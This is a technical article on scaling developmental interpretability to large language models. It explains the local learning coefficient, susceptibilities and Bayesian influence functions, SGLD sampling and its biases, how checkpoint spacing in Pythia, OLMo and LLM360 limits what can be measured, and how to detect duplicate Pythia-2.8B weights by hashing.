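# Scaling developmental interpretability methods to frontier language models

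## What these methods measure in a trained network

Developmental interpretability studies how structure forms in a neural network during training. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which training changes step by step until the function fits the data. Most interpretability research starts from the finished network and works backwards to its mechanisms. Developmental interpretability follows the mechanisms as they appear, on the reasoning that the changes along the way carry information about the final form, which is also why biologists study embryos. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) proposed the programme, and Timaeus, a research organisation that began work later that year, has since produced many of its results. The mathematics comes from singular learning theory, a branch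 of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, which describes a model by how its error varies near a particular setting of the weights.

The first results on language models came from a very small one. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer (the architecture behind current language models) with about 3 million parameters on part of the Pile, a large text collection. They estimated the local learning coefficient, which measures how tightly the data constrain the weights, at many points in training, and divided the run into five stages wherever the estimate levelled off. They then separately examined what the model had learned in each stage. In the first stage, it learned which token (a word or piece of a word) tends to follow which, and in the second it learned common longer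 sequences. Over the next two stages, it formed an induction circuit, a set of attention heads (units that move information from one position in the text to another) that continues a repeated passage by finding the earlier occurrence and copying what came after it.

An earlier version of that paper, *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), gives the size of the changes. The estimate rose by 26.4 in the first 900 steps and by another 22.5 up to step 6,500. It then fell by 1.57 up to step 8,500, and rose by 8.6 and 1.8 in the last two stages. The loss fell in all five stages, so it alone would not have shown that the third was different in kind.

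Frontier models, the most capable systems at any given time, can have hundreds of billions of parameters, roughly a hundred thousand times as many. Researchers have made the same kind of measurement on models between these sizes, namely the open Pythia language models at up to 6.9 billion parameters and a 9-billion-parameter reward model (a model that scores other models' answers), according to *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026).

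### Loss, checkpoints and singular models

A language model receives a stretch of text $x$ and assigns a probability to every possible next token $y$. Its loss is the average penalty for low probability on the token that actually came next. Over $n$ examples, with weights $w$,

$$L_n(w) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid x_i, w).$$

The population loss $L(w)$ is the same average over the whole distribution the examples came from. The theory concerns $L$, but any measurement has to use $L_n$. A checkpoint $w^*$ is a copy of the weights saved at one training step.

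Classical statistics mostly deals with regular models. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines these by two conditions: different weights always give different predictions, and the Fisher information, the matrix that measures how steeply the predictions change in each weight direction, is positive definite everywhere. Near its minimum, the loss of a regular model curves upwards in every direction. A model that fails either condition is singular, and neural networks are singular. For example, a deep linear network only multiplies its input by one matrix after another, $y = W_2W_1x$. Doubling every entry of $W_1$ and halving every entry of $W_2$ leaves the output unchanged. The same holds for any other nonzero factor, so the equally good settings form a continuous path along which the loss is flat. In a singular model, many nearby weight settings compute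 the same function, and curvature alone does not describe the loss near a minimum.

### The local learning coefficient

One way to express how much freedom the weights have is to ask how many nearby settings are almost as good as the trained one. Let $w^*$ be a local minimum of $L$, draw a small ball around it, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of the settings in that ball with $L(w) - L(w^*) < \epsilon$. As the tolerance $\epsilon$ shrinks, so does the volume. The volume at any one tolerance says little, because the tolerance is arbitrary, but the rate of shrinkage is a property of the minimum itself. Watanabe found the general form of the law, which Lau and colleagues adapted to the neighbourhood of a single setting:

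$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log \tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1} \quad \text{as } \epsilon \to 0.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). The constant $c$ and the multiplicity $m$, a whole number, matter less. When $m = 1$, the logarithm drops out.

Small cases show how the exponent behaves. With one weight $x$ and loss $x^2$, the condition $x^2 < \epsilon$ leaves an interval of length $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. With loss $x^4$, the interval has length $2\epsilon^{1/4}$, which is much longer when $\epsilon$ is small, and $\lambda = 1/4$. Ji and colleagues use a case with two weights and loss $(u+v)^2$. Raising $u$ and lowering $v$ by the same amount does not change the loss, so the settings with loss below $\epsilon$ fill a strip along the line $u = -v$. The strip's length depends only on the ball and its width is proportional to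 $\epsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$ even though the model has two parameters. The loss $u^2+v^2$ instead leaves a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$, which gives $\lambda = 1$.

The logarithm appears for a loss such as $u^2v^2$. The settings with loss below $\epsilon$ form a cross around the two axes, and their area within the square from $-1$ to $1$ is $4\epsilon^{1/2}\left(1 + \tfrac12\log\tfrac1\epsilon\right)$, so $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$.

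In a regular model with $d$ parameters, the loss rises quadratically along every direction, so each direction contributes $1/2$ and $\lambda = d/2$. Directions that the data leave free contribute nothing, and those along which the loss rises only as a fourth power contribute $1/4$ each. The LLC can be described as an effective count of constrained directions, though the count is weighted and can be fractional. Hoogland and colleagues, in the early version of their paper, advise against thinking of it as counting anything discrete.

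The example $x^4$ also shows why counting directions with nonzero curvature is not enough. Its second derivative at zero is zero, so a count based on curvature would report no effective dimensions even though the model's output depends on its weight. The teaching post *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* uses this failure to motivate the volume exponent, known in algebraic geometry as the real log canonical threshold (RLCT). The exponent also stays the same under a smooth, invertible change of variables, as Lau and colleagues prove, whereas curvature depends on the coordinates used for the weights.

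Furman and Lau (2024) express the same law in terms of information in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*. Halving a small tolerance multiplies the volume by $2^{-\lambda}$, so locating the good settings in weight space takes $\lambda$ more bits, which means that a model with a high LLC needs precise weights.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect the LLC to move in stages. In Bayesian inference, where one keeps a probability distribution over weights and updates it with data, the preference for one neighbourhood over another depends on its free energy, approximately

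$$n L_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n,$$

with lower values preferred. The first term grows with the loss and the second with the LLC. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 lower than another and an LLC 5 higher. At small $n$ the simpler solution wins in spite of its worse loss; at about 4,200 examples the two terms balance, and beyond that the distribution moves over to the more complicated solution. Ordinary training is not Bayesian inference, though, and Hoogland and colleagues say that the general connection between the two remains to be understood. They use it as an analogy that suggests where to look for stage boundaries, and the evidence that the boundaries mean something comes from their separate study of what the model learned.

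### Estimating it from sampled weights

Nobody can compute $V(\epsilon)$ directly in a space of millions of dimensions. The practical route is to draw random weight settings near the checkpoint and see how much worse they are. Lau and colleagues draw them from what is usually known as a localized posterior, with probability density

$$p(w) \propto \exp\!\left(-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right).$$

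Two forces shape this distribution. The inverse temperature $n\beta$ sets how strongly it favours low loss, and the localization strength $\gamma$ sets how strongly it pulls each draw back towards the checkpoint. The pull is necessary because the quantity is local: left to itself, a sampler could wander off to some other solution. Their estimate of the LLC is then

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\right),$$

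where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the draws. In words, it is the average excess loss of the sampled weights, in units that the temperature fixes.

A single direction shows why an average loss can count directions. If the loss rises as $\tfrac12\mu x^2$, with curvature $\mu$, and we ignore the pull, the draws follow a bell curve with variance $1/(n\beta\mu)$. The average excess loss is then $\tfrac12\mu \times 1/(n\beta\mu) = 1/(2n\beta)$. The curvature cancels because the draws spread further along a shallow direction than along a steep one, so the average excess loss is the same for both. Multiplying by $n\beta$ gives exactly $1/2$. The same calculation gives $1/4$ for a loss that rises as $x^4$, and 0 for a direction that does not affect the loss at all. The volume law assigns these same contributions.

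This agreement holds in general. If the volume of settings with excess loss below $\epsilon$ grows as $\epsilon^\lambda$, then the total weight $Z(t)$ that the distribution spreads over the neighbourhood, where $t = n\beta$, falls as $t^{-\lambda}$. The average excess loss is $-\frac{d}{dt}\log Z(t) = \lambda/t$, and multiplying it by $t$ gives $\lambda$.

With the pull switched back on, the cancellation is incomplete. For a quadratic loss with curvatures $\mu_i$, a formula that Ji and colleagues give amounts to

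$$\hat\lambda = \frac12\sum_i \frac{n\beta\mu_i}{n\beta\mu_i + \gamma}.$$

A direction with $n\beta\mu_i$ nine times $\gamma$ contributes 0.45 to the LLC estimate, close to the maximum of 0.5. If the two are equal, it contributes 0.25, the same as a true fourth-power direction without any pull, and if $\gamma$ is nine times larger, it contributes 0.05. The LLC estimate therefore depends on $n\beta$ and $\gamma$, while the theoretical LLC does not, and a single estimate cannot show whether a direction is degenerate or only shallow. The estimate for the 3-million-parameter transformer rose by about 58 over training, while a regular model of that size would have an LLC of 1.5 million. Degeneracy probably accounts for much of the gap, but there could also be many shallow directions that contribute little to the estimate at the chosen settings.

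Estimates of the learning coefficient can be checked in deep linear networks, for which mathematicians have worked out the exact values. Furman and Lau recovered those values by sampling in networks of up to 100 million parameters. No exact values are available for transformers, so Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, expect their estimates to rank attention heads in the right order but do not claim that the values themselves are accurate. They also note that the derivation of the estimate assumes the network is at a local minimum, which is unlikely for checkpoints from the middle of training.

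### Components, data shifts and single examples

An LLC for a whole network is one number per checkpoint, which is coarse. Wang and colleagues refined it by weight restriction: they sample only some of the weights while the rest stay at their trained values. The selected weights usually belong to one component, meaning one attention head or one MLP block (the other main unit of a transformer, which processes each position of the text separately). Split the weights into those of the component, $v$, and all the others, $u$. The draws then come from the same localized posterior with $u$ fixed at $u^*$,

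$$p(v) \propto \exp\!\left(-n\beta L_n(u^*, v) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert v - v^*\rVert^2\right),$$

and the estimator keeps its form. In the 3-million-parameter model this gave one curve over training for each head. The curves began alike and then separated, and when the researchers grouped them by shape, the groups matched the functions of the heads. Heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction, ended with low values; heads that store many particular word sequences ended with high ones.

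Researchers can vary the data as well as the weights. At the end of training, the model's two induction heads had almost identical estimates on ordinary training text, but one had a clearly higher estimate when Wang and colleagues computed the loss on code. Switching off each head in turn supported the interpretation that this head had specialised, because the text on which the loss rose most without it involved more syntax and structure.

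Susceptibilities turn this comparison between datasets into a rate of change. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, mix a small share $h$ of another dataset into the training distribution and ask how the average of some quantity $\phi$ over the localized posterior would respond. This needs no new training and, more surprisingly, no new sampling. The shift adds $h\,\Delta L(w)$ to the loss, where $\Delta L$ is the loss on the new dataset minus the loss on the old one, so weight settings that do badly on the new data lose probability. To first order, the average of $\phi$ moves in proportion to how $\phi$ and $\Delta L$ vary together across the draws already taken:

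$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\frac{d}{dh}\mathbb{E}[\phi]\Big|_{h=0} = -\operatorname{Cov}(\phi, \Delta L).$$

They choose $\phi$ to be the excess loss when only one component's weights move. The average of this excess loss gives the component's LLC estimate, so a susceptibility is close to the rate at which that component's LLC changes as the data change.

The calculation also works for a single token in its context, after subtracting the component's average over tokens. A negative value means that disturbances that harm the model overall also tend to harm its prediction of this token, which suggests that the component supports the prediction. A positive value suggests that the component works against the prediction. Baker and colleagues tabulated the values for many tokens and all the heads of the 3-million-parameter model. A standard statistical decomposition of the table separated the induction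 heads from the heads that store word sequences.

The Bayesian influence function, or BIF, applies the same idea to individual training examples. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, ask how the posterior average of $\phi$ would change if example $i$, with loss $\ell_i$, counted slightly more in training. The answer is again a covariance over sampled weights,

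$$\mathrm{BIF}(i, \phi) = -\operatorname{Cov}(\ell_i, \phi),$$

and $\phi$ is often the loss on some other example $j$. Suppose a model has a single weight $x$, the draws scatter around the trained value 0 in a bell curve with variance $s^2$, and the two examples have losses $\tfrac12(x-a)^2$ and $\tfrac12(x-b)^2$. The covariance is $ab\,s^2 + \tfrac12 s^4$. If both examples pull the weight in the same direction, $a$ and $b$ have the same sign, the BIF is negative, and giving one example more weight lowers the loss on the other. The term $ab\,s^2$ is what older influence methods compute from slopes and curvature. The extra $\tfrac12 s^4$ is there because the draws have some spread, and it grows quickly with that spread.

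Kreer and colleagues observe that the inverse temperature and localization strength help define the distribution under study, and that no rigorous account yet explains how to choose them. If the draws are poor, the LLC estimate, the susceptibilities and the BIFs are all unreliable, since each is computed from the same weights sampled around a checkpoint.

### The steps of a measurement

Researchers first choose which of the developer's saved checkpoints to study. The work grows quickly if they measure every component at every checkpoint. Pythia-1B, a language model with one billion parameters, has 154 public checkpoints and 144 components, so a complete sweep like the one Ji and colleagues made with the Fisher information covers 22,176 component-checkpoint pairs.

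The next step is sampling, usually by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes steps much like those of training and adds random noise to each. Timaeus reports that this uses more memory than training does, but that the usual ways of splitting a model across many processors keep this manageable. Its rule of thumb is that anyone who can train a model can also sample from it, though very few organisations can train a frontier model. The number of draws needed is less of a concern because, in Timaeus's experience, it grows far more slowly than the number of parameters, and a few hundred draws from a handful of separate runs often give consistent results even in large models. This consistency doesn't establish that the results are accurate, since runs with the same bias will also agree with one another.

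Tuning is considerably harder for larger models. Each combination of temperature, localization strength and step size needs its own sampling run, so a grid search that is easy with 3 million parameters soon takes too much compute with billions. Timaeus eased the problem by giving each weight its own step size, a technique borrowed from the optimizers that train large models.

Checking the draws means testing whether they stayed where the theory applies, and at the billion-parameter scale they may not have. Ji and colleagues found that under standard localization the draws moved each weight by several times its own magnitude and changed the model's predictions. Averages over such draws describe a wider region of weight space than the neighbourhood of the trained model. When the team strengthened the pull toward the trained weights enough to preserve the predictions, the draws reflected only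 that pull and carried no usable information about the loss. A researcher who tunes until the estimate looks stable could miss either failure.

The last step, interpretation, is connecting a change in the measurements to something the model has learned. In a two-layer transformer, a researcher can examine the heads one at a time and find out what each does. There is no such inventory for a pretrained model with billions of parameters, so Ji and colleagues had to intervene directly on components of Pythia-1B to identify a bracket-matching circuit before they could check whether the geometry was consistent with it.

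## Choosing a model with enough checkpoints

Every measurement described so far requires weights saved during training. If the developer saved none from the relevant part of the run, sampling cannot recover them. Developers of closed frontier models publish no intermediate checkpoints, so researchers rely on a few open families, mainly Pythia, OLMo and the LLM360 models.

A suitable model has checkpoints at close intervals early in training, when many changes happen within a few thousand steps. The researcher also needs the training data, or a good sample of it, because an LLC estimate computed on other text would describe a different loss landscape. Influence functions require the individual training examples. Pythia's checkpoints and preprocessed data are public, but *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) notes that the suite has no official validation set, so researchers who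 need text the models haven't seen must find it elsewhere.

The training schedule matters because it can itself cause changes in the estimates. In Pythia, the learning rate climbs until step 1,430 and then falls, so a bend in the LLC curve near that step could come from the optimizer. OLMo 3's training had three stages with different aims: general language, reasoning and long documents. If an estimate jumps between stages, the cause may be the new data rather than a change in the model's internal structure.

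### Saved steps, counted in tokens

The research group EleutherAI trained the Pythia models at sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The preliminary release had a checkpoint only every 1,000 steps. The current version, described in *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), added checkpoints at steps 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512. With the 143 checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 143,000, it has 154 in total.

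There are no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000. On a logarithmic scale this gap is no wider than its neighbours, because every interval from step 1 to step 2,000 is roughly a doubling. After that, the proportional gaps shrink steadily, and from step 10,000 to step 11,000 the step count grows by only 10%. The coarse early spacing is a problem because a language model does much of its initial learning during those doublings.

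Counting training tokens instead of steps makes model families easier to compare. Each Pythia step uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens in total. Step 512 therefore comes at about 1.07 billion tokens, step 1,000 at 2.10 billion and the last step at 299.9 billion.

The OLMo 2 family includes models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. In *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026) report that the first available checkpoint of the 7-billion model comes after 1 billion tokens, out of about 4 trillion in its main training phase. Pythia has ten checkpoints before that point and an eleventh very close to it. OLMo 3 has models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) used the smaller model's checkpoint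 at step 0 and no others before step 1,000.

LLM360's Amber and Crystal are useful for studying how data affect development because both have 7 billion parameters, but Amber was trained mostly on natural language and Crystal's training data included much more code. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) sampled about 20 checkpoints from each model within the first trillion tokens. They describe the spacing as roughly 20 billion tokens, though 20 checkpoints spread evenly over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart. Either spacing is close enough to rank skills by when they appear, as they set out to do, but far too wide to study the early changes, since 20 billion tokens is more than 9,500 Pythia steps.

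### Changes in the first few billion tokens

Several groups have dated early changes in Pythia closely enough to set them against the saved steps.

| Change | Tokens seen | Pythia steps | Saved checkpoints in that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct word forms begin to gain probability | under 100 million | before 48 | 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 |
| Pythia-1B goes from chance to above 90% on a grammar test | 128 million to 4 billion | about 61 to 1,907 | 64, 128, 256, 512, 1,000 |
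| The output matrix reorganizes | 1.07 to 3.4 billion | 512 to about 1,600 | 512, 1,000 |
| A retrained Pythia-160M reaches its low point on a naming task | about 6 billion | 2,850 | none (nearest: 2,000 and 3,000) |

The word-form result comes from Shirin Abkenar and colleagues, who compared the probabilities of right and wrong word forms, such as "books" and "book" after "I love". In Pythia, the right forms' advantage starts to grow before 100 million training tokens and levels off between 1 and 10 billion. OLMo 3's first checkpoint comes when this rise is already under way.

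In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) found the jump in grammar. To choose a few checkpoints to study in detail, they first tracked the model's accuracy and the similarity of its internal activations across the run, then picked the checkpoints at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. This is a sensible way to save compute, because every checkpoint needs its own sampling runs. Choosing by accuracy alone would be riskier, because a model can hold information internally before it shows up in the model's answers.

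He, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured such a delay in *Learning to Read Out*. They trained a simple classifier called a linear probe to tell from Pythia-6.9B's last hidden state whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural. By step 512 the probe was nearly perfect, but the model still chose between "is" and "are" at chance. The model turns hidden states into word scores through a matrix called the readout. In Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B, this matrix changed most between steps 512 and about 1,600. Only one saved checkpoint, step 1,000, falls between those steps, so the order of events during that period is largely invisible.

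The same group also showed that leaving out early checkpoints can hide changes that happen early in training. They broke the readout of Pythia-1B into recurring directions and tracked the strength of each one through training. About 24% of the directions peaked early and then faded. When they repeated the analysis on the same model without the checkpoints before step 256, the share that appeared to do so dropped to 0.02%.

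A study can miss early changes even when the developer saved checkpoints that would show them. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) trained probes on eight checkpoints of each of six Pythia models, starting at step 1,000, when the models had already seen 2.1 billion tokens. The probes were almost perfect at that step for every model size. Xun concludes that the information is readable essentially as soon as training begins, but the result shows only that it became readable by step 1,000. Pythia's eleven earlier checkpoints could narrow down when that happened.

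It is less clear how much an OLMo study misses by starting at 1 billion tokens, because the same changes may come later in longer runs. He and colleagues place the readout's largest change in OLMo-2-7B between steps 9,000 and 28,000, which is 1 to 3% of the main phase, or about 40 to 120 billion tokens. In Pythia the largest change came at 0.4 to 1.1% of training, so the two families are much closer in fraction of training than in token count. However, the OLMo peak did not stand out clearly from chance ($p = 0.12$). Word forms also level off later in OLMo 3, between 10 and 100 billion tokens. If fraction of training is the better guide, OLMo-2-7B's first checkpoint, at 0.025% of the main phase, corresponds to about step 36 of Pythia. The later parts of early development probably fall within the OLMo record, but Pythia is still the better choice for studying how these changes start.

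### Duplicate weights in Pythia-2.8B

Even when a model's list of checkpoints is complete, some checkpoints may not contain the weights from the training step on their label. Cheng, Wu and colleagues reported in *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (October 2026) that the Pythia-2.8B revisions published for steps 16,000, 64,000 and 143,000 load identical weights. They had checked 23 Pythia revisions before using any, and dropped the 2.8B model from their panel.

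Li had already described the problem in a February 2026 blog post, *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, and Xun's own check also revealed it. Li found five releases of the model, each with a standard version and a version trained on a deduplicated copy of the Pile. In the current standard release, the fault depends on which files the software loads. The single-file weights are the same at every step. The weights split across several files change from step to step, but they are copies of the deduplicated model's weights.

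In a developmental study, the single-file fault would be easy to mistake for a result. The LLC estimates would differ between checkpoints only by sampling noise, and a researcher who divides training into stages wherever the curve levels off would see one very long stage.

A hash function such as SHA-256 makes duplicates easy to find. It turns any sequence of bytes into a short fingerprint. Identical bytes always give the same fingerprint, and different bytes practically never do. Hashing the loaded weights is safer than hashing the files, because two files can store the same weights in different formats. The following Python code does this for the three affected steps.

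```python
import hashlib
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM

def weight_hash(repo, revision):
    model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(repo, revision=revision)
    h = hashlib.sha256()
    for name, tensor in sorted(model.state_dict().items()):
        h.update(name.encode())
        h.update(tensor.cpu().float().numpy().tobytes())
    return h.hexdigest()

steps = ["step16000", "step64000", "step143000"]
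hashes = [weight_hash("EleutherAI/pythia-2.8b", s) for s in steps]
assert len(set(hashes)) == len(steps), "duplicate weights"
```

The last line stops the program if any two fingerprints match. The researcher should also compare the model's checkpoints with those of the deduplicated version, because the split files would pass a check that only compares one model's steps with each other. Hashing finds only exact copies, and one of the older standard releases that Li examined was nearly identical to another model's final checkpoint. Measuring the loss of every checkpoint on a fixed text, and the cosine similarity between the weights of different checkpoints, would help to find such near copies.

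Hashes can't show which data a model was trained on, so Li briefly retrained the 2.8B model on both versions of the Pile. The published "deduplicated" checkpoints were consistently closer to the run on the standard version, which Li calls convincing but not conclusive evidence. This would fit with the earlier decision in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* to leave out Pythia-2.8B because of a possible mismatch between its checkpoints and the order of its training data. Li's table lists no noticeable faults in the preliminary release, but that release lacks the dense early steps. EleutherAI was repairing the corrupt files when Li wrote, so a later download may behave differently. Until someone settles which data the 2.8B model was trained on, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B are safer choices for work that depends on particular training examples.

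### Between two checkpoints

Even when the checkpoint files are intact, the gaps between checkpoints make the timing of a stage boundary uncertain. Suppose the LLC estimate is higher at step 1,000 than at steps 512 and 2,000. If the curve has a single peak in this range, the peak could lie anywhere between steps 512 and 2,000 (1.07 to 4.19 billion tokens). Researchers should report that interval, which noise in the estimates makes wider. If the intervals for two changes overlap, researchers can't tell which change came first.

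Sparse checkpoints can also hide a whole stage. In the 3-million-parameter transformer that Hoogland, Wang and colleagues studied, the estimate fell only between steps 6,500 and 8,500. Someone with checkpoints only at steps 900 and 8,500 would have recorded only a rise of 20.9 and missed one of the two stages in which the induction circuit formed.

The opposite mistake is to read too much into a single checkpoint. In Pythia-12B, Xun found that pushing the hidden state along a probe's direction significantly improved the model's answers at step 8,000, but at no other step tested. The effect may exist only briefly during training, or it may be noise, as Xun accepts, since about two of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint would cross the threshold by chance. Pythia has saved weights for every thousand steps around step 8,000, so anyone can test the neighboring checkpoints.

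Where no saved weights exist, one can interpolate between checkpoints. Drawing a line between two LLC estimates makes a plot easier to read but adds no information. Averaging the weights gives a model that one can test, and *Mode Dynamics* (2026) evaluates interpolated weights along the training path of Pythia-70M. But an LLC estimate at the averaged weights may describe a network that never existed during the run. In the small network $y = w_2w_1x$, for example, the settings $(w_1, w_2) = (1, 4)$ and $(4, 1)$ both compute $4x$, but their midpoint $(2.5, 2.5)$ computes $6.25x$.

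Retraining is more informative. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied a naming task on which Pythia models temporarily do worse than chance, because they learn to repeat a name before they learn to suppress the wrong one. The released checkpoints were too far apart to follow this dip, so Dahiya and Blondin trained a new Pythia-160M from a different random start and saved it every 50 steps through the transition. Performance was lowest at step 2,850. According to their notes on the new checkpoints, the new model's loss stays within 0.056 of the original's from step 2,000 onwards, but the two differ by 0.287 at step 1,000. The new run shows in detail how a model of this kind develops, but it is a poor substitute for the original in the gap between steps 512 and 1,000, where the two runs may be at different stages.

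Starting from the published step 0 removes the difference in initial weights. Li did this with Pythia-70M and compared the retrained weights with the published ones by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction. The similarity was 0.9999 at step 128, 0.990 at step 512 and 0.933 at step 1,000. Training on the wrong version of the Pile gave 0.922 at step 1,000, so most of the drift occurred even with the right data. In Li's experiments with the 2.8B model, the setting that mattered most was how many small batches each processor adds up before an update, probably because it changes the rounding errors.

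Restarting at step 512 would leave less time for drift, and the missing 488 steps are only 0.34% of the full run. But Pythia's optimizer, Adam, sets each update using running averages of past gradients, and the ordinary model downloads do not include these averages. EleutherAI does not serve the full training checkpoints at scale because this extra state makes them so large. A run restarted without the averages has to build them up again from zero, which disturbs training during the steps the researcher wants to see.

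A retrained run needs to be compared with the original at both ends of the gap. If the two runs' LLC estimates agree at steps 512 and 1,000, the retrained curve is a reasonable guide to the shape of the original curve between those steps. Findings about a particular attention head or training example are harder to carry over because they depend on the original run's exact weights, which are still missing.

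## Sampling weights near a trained network

Once the checkpoint files pass these checks, the researcher samples the localized posterior around each checkpoint, usually by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). The researcher discards the early steps of each run (the burn-in) and uses the weights from later steps as samples.

### One step of SGLD

If $w_t$ are the weights after $t$ steps, the next setting is

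$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{2}\Big[n\beta\, g_t + \gamma\,(w_t - w^*)\Big] + \sqrt{\eta}\;\xi_t.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss on a minibatch, and $\xi_t$ contains one standard normal random number per weight.

The program first picks a small random batch of data and computes the gradient, as in training. It scales the gradient by $n\beta$ and moves the weights against it, which lowers the loss. The second term pulls each weight back towards its value in the checkpoint, in proportion to its distance from that value. Finally, the program adds the noise. Without it, the weights would settle at the nearest local minimum.

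The noise is proportional to $\sqrt{\eta}$ because the variances of independent random moves add. Two steps of half the size give about the same total drift as one full step, and the same total noise variance. The spread of the draws therefore does not depend on $\eta$ when $\eta$ is small.

Exact samplers add a test to each step. The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA) proposes a similar move, compares the probabilities of the old and new settings, and sometimes rejects the move. This removes the error from taking finite steps, but both the gradient and the test need the loss over the whole dataset. On Pythia's 300 billion training tokens, a single exact gradient would take about as much compute as training the model. Even if the researcher defined the posterior on only a million sequences, each step would use as much data as 977 steps of Pythia's training.

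Furman and Lau compared the two samplers on a network small enough for both, with fewer than 1,000 weights and datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. The LLC estimates agreed at every dataset size, although SGLD used only 32 examples per step. SGLD was also much faster, and the difference in speed grew with dataset size.

Without the test, SGLD has two sources of bias. The first is the finite step. Take a direction with curvature $\mu$ and write $A = n\beta\mu + \gamma$ for the combined force of loss and pull. The offset $x$ from the minimum follows

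$$x_{t+1} = \left(1 - \frac{\eta A}{2}\right)x_t + \sqrt{\eta}\,\xi_t,$$

and its variance settles at

$$\frac{1}{A\,(1 - \eta A/4)}$$

instead of the correct $1/A$. The draws spread too widely, and the direction's contribution to the LLC estimate is too large by the same factor. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, checked this on the loss $u^2$, where the correct value is almost exactly 0.5. At two step sizes the theory predicts estimates of 0.526 and 0.556, and the runs gave 0.528 and 0.555.

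The second source is the minibatch. If one coordinate of the minibatch gradient has standard deviation $s$, it adds $(\eta n\beta s/2)^2$ to the variance of each step, on top of the intended $\eta$. The ratio of added to intended variance is $\eta(n\beta)^2s^2/4$. With $s = 0.1$ and $\eta = 10^{-5}$, it is 2.5% at $n\beta = 1{,}000$ but 250% at $n\beta = 10{,}000$. Larger batches lower this ratio by reducing $s$, and smaller steps lower it by reducing $\eta$.

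The textbook remedy is to shrink the step size during the run. Mensch, Holdijk and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation*, note that this makes the averages exact in the limit but increasingly slows exploration. LLC estimation normally uses a fixed step size instead, so *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the estimator as probably biased, by an amount that depends on the step size.

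### Steep and flat directions

The same formula shows why large networks are hard to sample. The offset stays bounded only if $1 - \eta A/2$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, which requires

$$\eta < \frac{4}{n\beta\mu + \gamma}.$$

Above this limit, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than before, so the loss diverges. In a flat direction, where $\mu = 0$, only the pull acts, and the chain needs about $2/(\eta\gamma)$ steps to lose its dependence on where it started. Plain SGLD uses one $\eta$ for every weight, so the steepest direction limits how fast the chain can move in all the others.

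Suppose that $n\beta\mu = 10^6$ in the steepest direction and that $\gamma = 100$. The limit on the step size $\eta$ is then about $4 \times 10^{-6}$. At $\eta = 10^{-6}$, a quarter of the limit, the steep direction loses half of its offset at each step, while a flat direction takes 20,000 steps to relax. The variance in the steep direction is still a third too large. Reducing that error to about 5% requires a step size five times smaller, which increases the flat direction's relaxation time to 100,000 steps.

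Moving the weights any distance along an exactly flat direction leaves the loss unchanged, so the LLC estimate is unaffected if the chain explores that direction poorly. In shallow directions, poor exploration makes the estimate too low. With the same $\gamma$ and $\eta = 10^{-6}$, a direction with $n\beta\mu = 100$ should contribute 0.25. But the chain starts at the checkpoint with no spread, and after 1,000 steps the variance in this direction has reached only 18% of its final value, so the contribution is 0.045. If a network had a million such directions, the estimate at that point would be too low by about 205,000.

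Ji and colleagues used plain SGLD for their sweep over the checkpoints of Pythia-1B. With their settings for one attention head, $\eta = 2.5 \times 10^{-5}$ and $\gamma = 0.012$, a chain would need about 6.7 million steps to relax along a flat direction, but each chain ran for 160. The pull toward the trained weights therefore had almost no effect along flat directions, and the step size and the number of steps determined how far the weights moved.

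Degenerate directions can also make a chain diverge. For the loss $x^4$, one step without the pull or the noise takes $x$ to $x(1 - 2\eta n\beta x^2)$. If $|x|$ exceeds $1/\sqrt{\eta n\beta}$, each step moves $x$ farther from zero. With $n\beta = 10^4$ and $\eta = 10^{-5}$, this boundary is at about 3.2, while typical draws lie around 0.1, so a run will normally finish before the noise carries it across. But normally distributed noise is unbounded, so a chain that ran forever would eventually diverge.

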